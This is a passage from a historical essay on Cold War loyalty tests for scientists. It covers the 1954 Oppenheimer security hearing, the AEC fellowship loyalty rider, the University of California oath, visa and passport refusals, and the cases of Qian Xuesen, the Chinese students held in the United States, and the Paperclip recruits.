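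Smyth's account had unintentionally encouraged the mistake. He could publish only material that had no bearing on making bombs, and most of that was theoretical physics, so readers got the impression that theorists had built the weapon. In April 1951 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy attributed to theorists "an almost diseased yearning to remold the world". In December 1956 a judge who had handled all five of the Berkeley theorists' cases inferred that the younger generation of pure physicists had "succumbed to Communistic propaganda".

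A simpler explanation is that investigators targeted the theorists because they knew Oppenheimer, and Kaiser agrees that they all did. The dates favour this explanation. The Army had taken Lomanitz off the project and refused Bohm in 1943, five years before the public came to think of the atomic secret as formulas. HUAC was largely following up wartime suspicions, and it also called Frank Oppenheimer and Peters, who did experimental work. Knowing Oppenheimer was not enough to make someone a target, though. Hans Bethe, who had run the theory division at Los Alamos under him, was president of the American Physical Society in 1954. The Berkeley physicists had communist ties in addition to knowing Oppenheimer.

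Kaiser suggests that the connection to Oppenheimer may explain who was targeted but not what they were accused of, which seems right. HUAC targeted Weinberg because of wartime surveillance, but it was the belief in a portable secret that led so many people to think a young theorist talking in a party official's house could have handed over the bomb. That belief also helps explain the publicity, including at least eight front-page headlines in the *New York Times* in 1948 and 1949. The two causes are hard to separate any further because there were little more than a dozen cases, nearly all from one circle of friends.

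### How Oppenheimer made enemies

After the war Oppenheimer chaired the General Advisory Committee, the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission. In October 1949, weeks after the government learned of the first Soviet atomic test, the committee considered whether to rush the development of a hydrogen bomb, which would use nuclear fusion and could be far more powerful than the bombs dropped on Japan. All eight members present advised against it on moral, political and technical grounds. The physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence lobbied against this advice, as did Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners. In January 1950 Truman ordered the work to continue.

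Teller and Oppenheimer disagreed about what made the country safe. The New York Review of Books describes Teller as a fierce anti-communist who equated security with maximum firepower. Oppenheimer thought the existing nuclear arsenal was enough.

The online history *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* describes several other quarrels. In 1949 Strauss told Congress that exporting radioactive isotopes was dangerous, and Oppenheimer's dismissive testimony publicly humiliated him. In 1951 Oppenheimer contributed to a report recommending smaller nuclear weapons to defend Western Europe. The next year he had a minor part in a study recommending air defences. Both reports angered the Air Force, which wanted bigger bombs and more long-range bombers. He also argued that the government should tell the public more about the arms race, and President Eisenhower at first liked the idea.

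Eisenhower made Strauss chairman of the Commission in the summer of 1953. Strauss told him he could not do the job if Oppenheimer had any connection with the atomic programme.

The formal accusation came from William Borden, former executive director of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Borden had already arranged a secret history of the hydrogen bomb programme that blamed Oppenheimer for delays; Physics Today's *John Wheeler's H-bomb blues* calls it a "bureaucratic weapon". On 7 November 1953 Borden wrote to Hoover that "more probably than not" Oppenheimer was a Soviet agent. The FBI found that Borden had distorted many of the facts, but still considered Oppenheimer a serious threat. A Commission security official called the letter "a rehash of old stuff".

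The letter arrived at a bad time for Oppenheimer. Eisenhower's attorney general had just accused Truman of protecting a spy, and some of Eisenhower's staff feared that Senator Joseph McCarthy would make similar accusations against their own administration. On 3 December Eisenhower ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and all secret information. Strauss, who hoped Oppenheimer would resign without a fight, showed him the charges on 21 December and gave him less than a day to decide. Oppenheimer refused to resign, because that would have meant agreeing that he was unfit to serve.

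### The charges and the hearing

The Commission made 24 allegations against Oppenheimer, according to Physics Today's *Planning reactions to the Oppenheimer security clearance review*. Most concerned his communist ties between 1938 and 1943. The Commission had known about most of this when it cleared him in 1947. The last allegation was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb before and after Truman's decision, and had persuaded other scientists not to work on it.

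Oppenheimer's dealings with Haakon Chevalier, a friend who taught French literature at Berkeley, damaged him most. *The Security Hearing of J. Robert Oppenheimer (1954)* (Linder, 2020) describes a dinner at the Oppenheimers' house in the winter of 1942–43. Chevalier followed Oppenheimer into the kitchen and told him that George Eltenton, a British scientist at Shell Oil, could pass information to a Soviet diplomat. Oppenheimer refused and, by his own account, called the idea treasonous. But he waited about eight months to tell anyone in authority. He then gave Eltenton's name but not Chevalier's, and told Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash a false story about several approaches to other people. He named Chevalier only in December 1943, when Groves ordered him to. In 1946 he told the FBI that he had invented the earlier story to protect his friend.

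Gordon Gray, a former Secretary of the Army, chaired the board. Its other members were Thomas Morgan, an industrialist, and Ward Evans, a chemist. They met from 12 April to 6 May 1954 and heard forty witnesses. Under the Commission's rules the hearing was an inquiry, but Strauss organised it more like a prosecution. He selected the board and hired an aggressive trial lawyer, Roger Robb, to present the case. Before the hearing, Robb spent a week going through Oppenheimer's files with the board, in sessions that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not attend.

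The FBI also tapped telephones and bugged offices that Oppenheimer and his lawyers used. In the first half of 1954, an FBI liaison officer carried at least 273 reports from this surveillance to Strauss or Robb. Strauss later thanked the FBI, saying the Commission had known Oppenheimer's moves in advance.

Oppenheimer's lawyers knew much less than Robb, who got his Q clearance in eight days. Lloyd Garrison, who led the defence, at first decided not to apply for a clearance, then asked for one on 26 March but did not get it in time. The Commission refused his requests for documents, including the minutes of its 1947 decision to clear Oppenheimer. It declassified some of the papers during the hearing so that Robb could confront Oppenheimer with them on the witness stand. Garrison complained that this could make ordinary lapses of memory look like dishonesty.

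Teller testified on 28 April that he believed Oppenheimer was loyal but often found his actions confused and hard to understand. He wanted the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more". If the question was wisdom and judgement since 1945, he added, it would be wiser not to grant a clearance. He questioned the quality of Oppenheimer's advice but gave the board no reason to think Oppenheimer would reveal secrets. Many physicists never forgave Teller. Vannevar Bush defended Oppenheimer, telling the board that he was being "pilloried because he had strong opinions" (transcript edited by Polenberg, 2002).

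### The Peters letter

The board used Oppenheimer's treatment of Bernard Peters as part of its evidence that he gave way under pressure. AIP's *Oppenheimer–Condon–Peters* (2025) reconstructs what happened. In a closed session in June 1949, HUAC asked Oppenheimer to confirm things he had told a security officer during the war. He confirmed that he had called Peters and Bohm "truly dangerous". He also said Peters had been a communist in Germany. Peters had been an anti-Nazi activist there and had spent several months in the Dachau concentration camp.

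Someone leaked the testimony to a newspaper in Rochester, where Peters taught. Condon wrote Oppenheimer a furious letter accusing him of trying to "buy immunity for yourself by turning informer". Bethe and another theorist, Victor Weisskopf, wrote more gently, and Peters and Frank Oppenheimer confronted him in person. According to Robert Marshak, a physicist at Rochester, Valentine demanded evidence and threatened to sue. In July Oppenheimer published a letter in a Rochester newspaper. He vouched for Peters's loyalty and argued that a scientist should not lose a teaching post for holding radical opinions, but repeated that Peters had taken part in the communist movement in Germany.

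Condon's angry letter reached the government by accident. He had left copies in the attic of his official house when he moved out in 1951. An employee inspecting the house found them and gave them to a shop owner, who told McCarthy's investigators about them.

Time's *A Matter of Character* reported at the time that the board thought Oppenheimer had acted improperly in this episode by saying one thing in secret and another in public. The board also found him susceptible to influence, citing Condon's part in this case and an earlier one. In the earlier one, in 1943, Condon had written him an outraged letter about the Army's plan to draft Lomanitz, and Oppenheimer had protested to the Army. The board concluded that he put loyalty to friends above "reasonable obligations to the country and to the security system".

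Oppenheimer testified that the real pressure had come from people who were regretful rather than belligerent, such as Bethe, Weisskopf and his brother. Being moved by a friend's plea to help a man keep his job is very different from giving secrets to someone who threatens you, though it does not show that he was immune to pressure. The board did not address Oppenheimer's readiness to inform on Peters in the first place, which could equally have been a response to pressure. Condon thought Oppenheimer had become "kind of a frightened man".

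### The board and the Commission disagree about the reasons

On 27 May 1954 the board recommended, by two votes to one, against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance. It nevertheless found that he was loyal and had shown "an unusual ability to keep to himself vital secrets", and it rejected the charge that he had openly opposed the hydrogen bomb after Truman's decision. But it decided that the programme would have moved faster with his enthusiastic support, and it called his conduct on the subject "sufficiently disturbing to raise a doubt". It was also troubled that he was still seeing Chevalier, with whom he had dined in Paris in December 1953.

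Evans, the only scientist on the board, dissented. He objected that the Commission had already cleared Oppenheimer in 1947 on practically the same information. He wrote that refusing to clear him now would be "a black mark on the escutcheon of our country" (quoted in the foreword to McMillan, 2018, *The Ruin of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

The board's demand for enthusiasm alarmed physicists most. In a statement that Physics Today printed that July, the American Physical Society's council compared charges based on policy disagreements to those "customary in Russia". The council warned that an adviser who feared such charges might give advice that was "politically safe rather than technically valid".

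Kenneth Nichols, the Commission's general manager, acknowledged these objections in his recommendation of 12 June. He wrote that Oppenheimer had no sinister motives in opposing the hydrogen bomb. Nichols said he had considered the subject only as evidence about Oppenheimer's truthfulness. Oppenheimer's lawyers first read the recommendation after the Commission had made its decision and published the document. The Commission let them file a written brief but refused to hear oral argument.

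The newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists reported that the chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy might hold hearings if the Commission cleared Oppenheimer, but saw no need for an inquiry if it upheld the board. Strauss had the transcript of the board's hearing published on 15 June, although Gray had assured witnesses more than thirty times that it was confidential.

On 29 June the Commission voted four to one against Oppenheimer, a day before his consulting contract expired. Strauss, Joseph Campbell and Eugene Zuckert signed the majority opinion, which found "fundamental defects in his 'character'" and communist associations "far beyond the tolerable limits of prudence". Thomas Murray wrote a separate opinion and was the only commissioner to call Oppenheimer disloyal.

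The Atomic Energy Commission claimed that neither it nor the board had attached importance to Oppenheimer's opinions in the 1949 debate. This is hard to believe of the board, which had criticised his lack of enthusiasm at length. But the Commission's majority did rest its own case on his honesty, giving six examples. The first was the story he told Pash. If he had lied in 1943, he had committed a crime then, and if the story was true, he had committed perjury in 1954. Another was the Peters letter, and the remaining four concerned communists he had known and a letter from the chemist Glenn Seaborg.

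Seaborg, a member of the General Advisory Committee, had missed its 1949 meeting because he was in Sweden. Oppenheimer told the board that nobody had known Seaborg's views on the hydrogen bomb. Robb then produced a letter from Oppenheimer's own files in which Seaborg wrote that he could not conclude that the country should not build it. Oppenheimer had left the letter out of his report to the Commission.

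Smyth, by now a commissioner and the only physicist on the Atomic Energy Commission, cast the only vote for Oppenheimer. In his dissent, he answered the examples in turn. Seaborg had called his own thoughts tentative and raised no objection when the committee reviewed its advice in December. Two of the supposed lies, about Weinberg and another communist, depended on a garbled transcript. Oppenheimer had supported Lomanitz's return in 1943, but he did so in a letter to John Lansdale, the officer he had told about Lomanitz's party membership. Oppenheimer had also sent HUAC a copy of the Peters letter, so he was not acting in secret. Smyth called the lie to Pash "inexcusable", but it was eleven years old, and he found nothing like it since.

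Smyth also disagreed with the majority about what the Commission had to decide. He thought character and associations mattered only as evidence of whether a person would reveal secrets. Investigators had watched Oppenheimer for much of the past eleven years and had found no sign that he had ever revealed any. The majority wanted someone with access to secrets to meet "exemplary standards of reliability, self-discipline, and trustworthiness". That standard is reasonable for a senior official, but a person can fall short of it without being likely to leak anything.

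### Was the finding defensible?

The best case for the decision begins with Oppenheimer's conduct in 1943, when he was head of the bomb laboratory. Soviet intelligence tried to reach him through a go-between, and he delayed reporting the approach, misled the officer investigating it and protected the go-between. He admitted under oath that his silence had impeded the investigation. An ordinary employee who did this would have lost their clearance at once. The majority complained that Oppenheimer had "consistently placed himself outside the rules which govern others", and his wartime waiver gives this some support.

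Nichols also asked why Oppenheimer, if he was trying to protect an innocent friend, invented a story that made Chevalier look more deeply involved in espionage. Oppenheimer never gave a good answer. Nichols inferred that the 1943 story was substantially true. It is at least as likely that Oppenheimer improvised badly. He wanted to warn the Army about Eltenton without exposing Chevalier, and he told the board that the story was false before Robb produced the recording of it. Under either explanation, he made false statements about an espionage attempt in wartime.

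Zuckert offered a more general defence in a separate statement published by the Atomic Energy Commission. He argued that officials can rarely say exactly how a person might endanger security, so they have to consider what tends to raise the risk, and experience had taught them that some associations and defects of character do. This is a fair description of how a clearance works, but it is less persuasive about Oppenheimer, because the government had been watching him for more than a decade and no longer needed to rely so heavily on general tendencies.

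Evidence published since then helps the majority on the question of whether Oppenheimer had belonged to the Communist Party, which he always denied. The historian Gregg Herken found unpublished memoirs by Chevalier's former wife and by Gordon Griffiths, a Berkeley communist, that describe Oppenheimer as belonging to a secret party group for professors until about 1942. His biographers Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin thought the group was closer to a discussion group whose members did not carry party cards. The historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr concluded from Soviet intelligence records that Oppenheimer had been a party member but had never spied.

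If Oppenheimer was a Communist Party member, he lied about it for years, sometimes under oath, and the Commission would have had a stronger case than the one it published. But the Soviet records also support Smyth's prediction that Oppenheimer would keep the secrets he knew.

The timing of the case against Oppenheimer is harder to defend. Officials had known about his lie to Pash since 1946 at the latest and had renewed his access anyway. By 1953, however, he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, his chief opponent ran the Commission, and the White House was afraid of McCarthy. The government also needed him less, since he was now an occasional consultant.

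On 16 December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer died, the Secretary of Energy, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the 1954 decision, so it no longer has legal force. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022) described a "flawed process that violated the Commission's own regulations". She concluded in her order that the violations were "material to the fairness of the proceeding". The order did not address whether Oppenheimer had lied, had belonged to the Communist Party or should have kept his clearance.

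## How did loyalty tests reach unclassified research and foreign scientists?

Congress, state officials and universities took tests designed for people with access to secrets and applied them to people who had none. By the mid-1950s a physicist could fail a political test when applying for a fellowship, a teaching job, a research grant, a visa or a passport. Officials could not justify these tests as protecting secret documents, so they argued that taxpayers should not support communists, or that a scientist's skills should themselves be kept from a rival country.

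### A communist studying relativity

The Atomic Energy Commission paid for fellowships in basic science but let the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, choose the fellows on academic merit. Fellows who needed Restricted Data went through security clearance, but nobody checked the politics of the rest. On 12 May 1949 Congressman W. Sterling Cole of New York charged that one of them, Hans Freistadt, was a communist. Freistadt admitted it, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Communist Grad Student Freistadt Fired from UNC Teaching Position*. He was a 23-year-old naturalised American, born in Austria, who taught physics part-time at the University of North Carolina. Time reported that he had received $1,600 to study general relativity.

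David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, defended the award. When a congressman asked whether he would keep a communist in school at the government's expense, he replied "I would", according to Time. The Council also defended it, but both soon gave way to hostile press coverage. Lilienthal agreed to require every fellow to take a loyalty oath and sign an affidavit denying membership of the Communist Party. On 24 May the Council's board accepted these conditions and voted to oppose any further ones.

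Freistadt lost his teaching job on the same day. The Council reportedly said at first its grant to him was a contract it would have to honour, but later refused to support him in any form. FAS called this a clear case of discrimination for openly held political beliefs. His university went on excluding communists and introduced a new oath, as The Harvard Crimson's *Firing Fought in New York; U.N.C. Imposes New Oath* recounts.

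Leo Szilard thought scientists should have fought the affidavit. Several leading physicists had called it reasonable, apparently hoping that Congress would then listen to their objections to FBI checks. Szilard compared them to the German learned societies that accepted the dismissal of junior Jewish staff in 1933 to protect tenured professors. The comparison was extreme, but he predicted the next steps well. He argued that if the government could reasonably ask students whether they were communists, it could also investigate whether their answers were true, then investigate fellows of the planned National Science Foundation, and eventually the staff of any university that took federal money.

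Congress took the first of these steps that summer. Senator Joseph O'Mahoney attached a rider to the Commission's budget, and the Senate passed it by voice vote on 2 August. The text, printed in the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949), barred the Commission from paying a fellow if an FBI report on the fellow's "character, associations, and loyalty" gave reasonable grounds to believe the fellow disloyal. The rider combined the investigation in the 1946 Atomic Energy Act with the test in Truman's loyalty order, and applied both to students who neither worked for the federal government nor handled secrets.

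O'Mahoney argued that fellows should meet the same requirements as federal employees. Some senators mistakenly believed the rider would protect atomic secrets. Others thought the Commission was training its future staff and would save money by investigating them first. The largest group, according to FAS, believed the government should not pay to educate anyone of doubtful loyalty. Many of these senators privately disliked the rider but thought the public wanted Congress to do something.

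Oppenheimer had already answered most of this in *A Letter to Senator McMahon* (1949). He cited a wartime estimate that no more than 15% of scientists, even in the most relevant fields, would work on atomic energy, so most fellows would never join the Commission's staff. He also argued that the country was paying for discoveries, not doing the student a favour. Frédéric Joliot, a communist, and his wife Irène, who sympathised with the party, had discovered artificial radioactivity, then the basis of almost every peaceful use of atomic energy. Oppenheimer also doubted that a student's politics at twenty could predict loyalty at thirty.

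Oppenheimer's General Advisory Committee said it was "horrified" at the idea of extending a "semi-police" system to young people. In a passage preserved with an Atomic Energy Commission letter (1950), the committee added that FBI checks would cost more than occasionally wasting a fellowship on a communist.

These arguments refuted the claims about security and cost. They were less likely to persuade a voter who objected on principle to paying a communist, and that objection prevailed in the vote.

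The rider soon changed the purpose of the fellowships. The National Academy recommended that the Council stop running the programme. Under a compromise described in Physics Today's *Institute Doings*, the Council would renew existing doctoral fellowships but award no new ones, and would give postdoctoral fellowships only to people who needed secret information. In February 1950 the Commission announced a replacement programme for doctoral students, run by regional institutions, with closer limits on what they could study. The next year, the Oak Ridge Institute of Nuclear Studies was offering 250 awards of $1,600, the amount Freistadt had received, to students "considered suitable for employment" by the Commission, according to The Harvard Crimson's *AEC, IIE will Award Fellowships to Grads*. A programme for supporting open science had become a way of recruiting staff, which was closer to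 how the senators had described it in 1949.

### Grants and university jobs

Szilard's second prediction nearly came true in March 1950, when the House of Representatives voted to require FBI loyalty checks for fellows and employees of the National Science Foundation. Another amendment required full FBI clearance for any foreign national associated with the foundation "in any way whatsoever". The FBI objected to certifying people's loyalty because it wanted only to investigate them. The final law, which Truman signed in May, required an oath and an affidavit from fellows but no FBI check.

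Much of American physics could have come under such rules. By Physics Today's count, 56% of the pages in the 1949 *Physical Review* reported research that the government had at least partly paid for.

The Public Health Service went further than the foundation, refusing or ending grants for unclassified research when it had substantial information that a scientist was disloyal. Its parent department acknowledged the practice in 1954 and said it had affected fewer than thirty of about 14,000 people. Those affected received no charges and no hearing. One was the chemist Linus Pauling, who campaigned against nuclear weapons. When two of his colleagues applied under their own names to continue much the same research, the Service funded it, so public money still reached his laboratory. In 1956 a committee of the National Academy recommended judging unclassified research only on the scientist's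 competence and integrity, and the Eisenhower administration agreed.

Political conditions on student aid lasted longer. The 1958 National Defense Education Act required students to take an oath and sign an affidavit to receive federal aid (Braiterman, *NDEA Grants Ignite Debate Over Cold War Loyalty*). Harvard and other universities withdrew from the loan programme in protest, and Congress dropped the affidavit in 1962.

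Universities also dismissed staff on their own authority. The historian Ellen Schrecker found that roughly a hundred academics across all subjects lost their jobs for political reasons during this period, a small share of the profession. Her count leaves out people whom universities quietly declined to hire. Physicists were unusually at risk because of the bomb. Four of the five Berkeley scientists whom HUAC pursued over "Scientist X" lost university posts.

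### The California oath

The University of California had banned communists from its staff in 1940, and from 1942 employees also swore to support the federal and state constitutions. In early 1949 state legislators proposed anti-communist tests for all state employees. The university's president, Robert Sproul, tried to forestall them by proposing an oath of his own. By April 1950 the regents, who governed the university, had settled on a statement that all employees had to accept each year to be paid. In it, they declared that they did not belong to the Communist Party or any group advocating the violent overthrow of the government, and that they had no commitments that conflicted with impartial scholarship.

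Most professors accepted the ban on communists. Those who refused to sign objected to a political condition on their jobs and to an annual contract that in effect ended tenure. According to the UCI School of Humanities, nobody produced evidence at any point in the dispute that any of the faculty were party members.

*Panofsky Agonistes* (Jackson, 2008) describes a compromise that let professors who would not sign explain their reasons to a faculty committee. On 23 June 1950 the regents voted to dismiss 157 academic and non-academic employees, but kept 62 professors who had used this procedure. In July they reaffirmed the compromise by ten votes to nine. In August they abandoned it and dismissed the 31 professors who still had not signed.

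In February 1951 a faculty committee counted 26 professors "ejected" and 37 who had resigned in protest, according to the Daily Bruin (1998). The committee's lower count of dismissals may leave out people whose cases had since changed. Time reported that another 47 scholars had declined invitations to teach or lecture there.

Among the physicists, Gian Carlo Wick and Harold Lewis lost their jobs at Berkeley, and Geoffrey Chew and Howard Wilcox resigned. Deseret News' *50 years later professors still shudder over Cold War loyalty oath* (1999) recounts that the university's Los Angeles campus dismissed David Saxon, who later returned and became president of the whole university in 1975. Jackson counts six departures from Berkeley's physics department because of the oath, including Robert Serber and all the department's other theorists. The total should be five, because Serber had signed the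 oath, as the historian Robert Crease pointed out in letters printed by Physics Today (2009), and left mainly because of the rift between Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence.

The fifth was Wolfgang Panofsky, an experimentalist who had also signed the oath. His father, a German art historian who had lost his post under the Nazis, told him that he should not have signed. After the June dismissals, Panofsky decided to leave. Lawrence took him to the house of John Francis Neylan, the regent who led the campaign for the dismissals, and Neylan lectured him for two hours. A Berkeley colleague warned Panofsky that he would "fade away" at Stanford, but he moved there in 1951 and later became the first director of its linear accelerator centre.

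Staff at Los Alamos also had to sign the oath, because the university ran the laboratory. Those who handled atomic secrets already needed a clearance, so their signatures added almost nothing to security. Kenneth Ford, a young physicist there, remembered that only two of about 3,000 employees had refused. Ford was one of them, but he signed when the director said he would otherwise have to dismiss him. The other, John Manley, left for a post he had already accepted at the University of Washington.

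Refusing to sign could also damage a career elsewhere. The physics department at the University of Pennsylvania hired Wick, but the university's trustees overruled the appointment because he had refused the oath. He found a post at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in 1951.

The professors eventually won in court. Edward Tolman, a psychologist and the brother of the physicist Richard Tolman, led the lawsuit, and in October 1952 the California Supreme Court ordered the university to reappoint those who had sued (*Tolman v. Underhill*). The judges declined to discuss civil rights or academic freedom. They held that the loyalty of university teachers was a matter for the whole state, which already prescribed an oath for its employees, so the regents could not add their own.

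That reasoning favoured the legislature, which had passed an oath for all public employees in October 1950. Employees had to swear that they did not advocate the violent overthrow of the government or belong to a group that did, and that they had not done so in the past five years. The California Supreme Court upheld this law at the same time and applied it to a university employee who had signed the regents' statement but refused the state's. A professor could therefore win reinstatement and still have to swear to something similar. The state required this denial until 1967.

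### Visas for visitors

The Internal Security Act of September 1950 barred foreigners who were or had been members of communist parties or related organisations. The Immigration and Nationality Act of 1952 kept most of these rules. Congress passed both acts over Truman's veto. A physicist who wanted to visit applied to an American consul, who asked about past memberships and could also refuse anyone thought likely to act against the public interest. Officials in Washington could waive the ban for a short visit, but that took time. The consul did not have to give detailed reasons for a refusal, and the physicist could not appeal to a court.

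A consul who gave a communist a visa might face trouble in Congress, but nobody was likely to punish him for making a physicist wait. Many applicants therefore got no answer until the conference they hoped to attend was over. In September 1951 Mark Oliphant, who had carried the Frisch–Peierls memorandum to the British government, applied for a visa to attend a nuclear physics conference in Chicago. The Americans neither refused nor granted it. Peierls, who had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos with American approval, was refused a visa for the same conference and given one the following year.

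A committee of the Federation of American Scientists under Victor Weisskopf collected cases of foreign scientists who had trouble getting visas, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* devoted most of its October 1952 issue to the subject. The committee estimated that at least half of the foreign scientists who tried to enter the country had some difficulty. For French scientists, many of whom had links to communist groups, its estimate was 70 to 80%. These figures may be too high, because the committee was more likely to hear about scientists who had trouble. There is no official count of scientists to check them against.

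The best-known visa refusal came in 1954. Paul Dirac, a British Nobel laureate and one of the founders of quantum mechanics, had planned to spend a year at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where Oppenheimer was director. He had visited before without trouble, but this time the consulate told him he was ineligible under the 1952 act, without saying what in his record disqualified him. The reason was probably his several trips to the Soviet Union in the 1930s and his friendship with the Soviet physicist Peter Kapitza.

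Three Princeton physicists, including John Wheeler, wrote to the *New York Times* that the law looked like "organized cultural suicide". Wheeler was an anti-communist who had worked on the hydrogen bomb, so he was not objecting out of sympathy with Dirac's Soviet friends. The State Department reversed the decision that summer, but by then Dirac had arranged to go to India.

### Passports for Americans

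The State Department could also keep American scientists at home by refusing them passports. In early 1952 it told Pauling that his proposed trip to a London meeting on protein structure "would not be in the best interests of the United States". He received a limited passport that summer, but the department refused him again in 1954. It relented that November after he won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and needed to travel to Stockholm.

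It is doubtful that the first refusal cost Pauling the discovery of the structure of DNA. According to a popular story, he would otherwise have seen Rosalind Franklin's X-ray photographs in London, but he visited England in the summer of 1952 and did not go to see them.

Martin Kamen, a chemist who had helped discover carbon-14, waited much longer than Pauling. He applied for a passport in 1947 and got one in 1955, after suing.

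In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled for an artist and a psychiatrist who had refused to answer questions about communist membership. It held, by five votes to four, that the Constitution protects the freedom to travel as part of a person's liberty, and that Congress had not authorised the State Department to withhold passports because of a person's beliefs. As in *Greene v. McElroy* the following year, the Court avoided deciding what restrictions Congress itself could authorise. In 1964 it struck down a separate law that denied passports to members of communist organisations. Neither passport ruling helped foreign scientists, because they were seeking to enter the United States as foreigners.

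### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen, whose name Americans usually wrote as Tsien Hsue-shen, came to the United States from China in 1935 to study aeronautics. He earned his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) under Theodore von Kármán and joined the group of rocket enthusiasts whose work led to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He received a security clearance during the war. In 1945 the government sent him to Germany with the temporary rank of colonel to question captured engineers, including Wernher von Braun, who had led development of the V-2 missile. By 1949 Qian was a professor at Caltech and had applied for American citizenship.

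On 6 June 1950, FBI agents asked Qian whether he had belonged to a Communist Party group in Pasadena in the late 1930s. He denied it. He had attended social gatherings with Sidney Weinbaum, a Caltech chemist whom prosecutors were about to charge with lying about party membership. Officials withdrew his clearance at about the same time. He could still teach, but much of the research in his field was secret, and he decided to go back to China.

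Qian told Dan Kimball, the Under Secretary of the Navy, that he planned to leave. Kimball wanted him to stay and urged officials to stop him, reportedly saying that Qian was worth several army divisions. In August immigration officers ordered Qian not to leave the country. Customs officers seized about 1,800 pounds of books and papers that he had packed for shipping, and newspapers reported that they included secret codes. Some of the "codes" were tables of logarithms, and investigators found no stolen secrets. In September officers arrested Qian and held him for two weeks, until he was released on $15,000 bail.

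Immigration officials then sought to deport Qian as a foreigner who had been a communist, while other officials wanted to keep him in the country because they thought he knew too much. In 1951 the immigration officials ruled that he was deportable. Their main evidence was testimony from former Los Angeles police officers who had spied on the local party. The officers connected Qian to an alias on a membership list but produced no document in his own name. For the next four years he had to stay within Los Angeles County and report regularly to the immigration service. Caltech kept him on as a professor, and he moved into the theory of automatic control, which did not require secret information.

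In 1955 Qian got a letter out to a family friend in China, asking for help. Chinese diplomats raised his case at talks with the Americans in Geneva. On 4 August, a few days after China announced the release of eleven captured American airmen, immigration officials told Qian that he could leave. Historians often call this an exchange, and the timing supports that view, although the United States had been reconsidering its restrictions on Chinese scientists for months. Qian sailed on 17 September with his wife and two children.

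### How much did China owe him?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem* argues that Qian's expulsion created today's strategic situation. He did become the most important figure in China's early missile programme. Early in 1956 he sent the government a plan for developing an aerospace industry, and that October he became head of a new missile research academy. Few of its young engineers had ever seen a missile, so he taught them the basics. He knew how to organise a large technical project, a skill China's leaders badly needed, and his reputation helped him win their support.

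But Soviet help contributed more to China's first missile. In October 1957 Moscow agreed to provide missiles, drawings and specialists, and it soon delivered the R-2, a Soviet missile developed from von Braun's V-2. The Chinese first launched their copy in November 1960, a few months after the Soviet specialists had left. The first missile they developed beyond the R-2 crashed in 1962 and flew successfully in 1964. In 1966 an improved version carried a nuclear warhead to its target.

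Other engineers, several of them also trained in the United States or Britain, led the design of individual missiles. Qian had lost access to American secrets in 1950, and his wartime work was on much smaller rockets. His biographer Iris Chang concluded that he contributed more as a leader and planner than as a designer. China had Soviet help and a government determined to build missiles, so it would almost certainly have built them without him. It probably would have taken longer, but nobody can say how many years longer.

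He also might not have stayed in America if officials had left him alone. He had visited China in 1947, when the Nationalists still governed, and considered a university presidency there. His wife was the daughter of a Nationalist military strategist, so he was an unlikely recruit for the new communist government. But he returned to America, applied for citizenship and took a permanent post at Caltech, so the withdrawal of his clearance is the most plausible reason he left. Kimball later called his treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

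### The students who could not leave

When the communists took power in China in October 1949, about 5,000 Chinese students and scholars were in the United States. At first the American government paid the fares of many who wanted to go home. After China entered the Korean War in late 1950, officials began stopping people from leaving if their training might help China's army. They used emergency powers that dated from the world wars. They could order a student in science, engineering or medicine not to leave, and a student who disobeyed could be fined or imprisoned.

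Most Chinese students never received such an order, because they did not try to leave or had studied subjects that did not worry officials. American diplomats later put the number of orders at just under 130. Officials issued them based on nationality and skills, and did not need to suspect the person of communism or spying. Many more students probably stayed because they did not want to draw attention to themselves by applying to leave.

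Even before these orders, the government was choosing badly whom to stop. In August 1950 the liner *President Wilson* left Los Angeles with more than a hundred Chinese students and scholars on board. When it reached Japan, American forces took off Zhao Zhongyao, a physicist who had bought accelerator parts in the United States, and two other scientists, and held all three for about two months. Deng Jiaxian, a 26-year-old who had just finished a doctorate in nuclear physics at Purdue University, continued on the same ship and later led the theoretical design of China's first atomic bomb. He had no reputation at the time, and a screener could hardly have known what he would do.

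The United States lifted the remaining orders in 1955, and in September it agreed with China that each side's civilians were free to go home. More than a thousand Chinese scholars and students had returned by the late 1950s. Most of the others stayed and became permanent residents or citizens. The orders had delayed some departures by up to four years, and in Qian's case they gave the Chinese government a grievance to publicise.

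### The German specialists

While officials excluded people for old communist ties, they recruited scientists who had worked for Nazi Germany. The largest effort, Project Paperclip, began in July 1945. Between May 1945 and December 1952, 642 foreign specialists, most of them German or Austrian, entered the United States under Paperclip and related programmes, according to *Physicists as reparations?* (Hagmann, 2023). The aim was partly to use their knowledge, and increasingly to keep it from the Soviet Union. A 1949 list of Austrians whom the US government wanted to keep from returning home "at all costs" included Lise Meitner, Erwin Schrödinger and Wolfgang Pauli, none of whom had been Nazis.

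Investigators checked the recruits' political records, but Nazi Party membership did not disqualify them. In 1946 Truman approved a policy that excluded active supporters of Nazism and admitted people whose participation had been only nominal. Intelligence officers had some reports on valuable recruits rewritten because they were too damaging. Von Braun had been a party member and an officer in the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the concentration camps. Prisoners built his V-2 missiles underground, and thousands died. He became an American citizen in April 1955, five months before Qian sailed for China.

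The immigration laws made a similar distinction. The 1950 act excluded members of "totalitarian" parties, which at first caused trouble for former Nazis and fascists. The 1952 act defined a totalitarian party as one that advocated totalitarian rule in the United States, so past membership of the German Nazi Party was usually no obstacle. But the act named communist parties explicitly and excluded their members by default. Former communists could still enter in some circumstances, such as when they had joined as children or under compulsion, or had actively opposed communism for at least five years.

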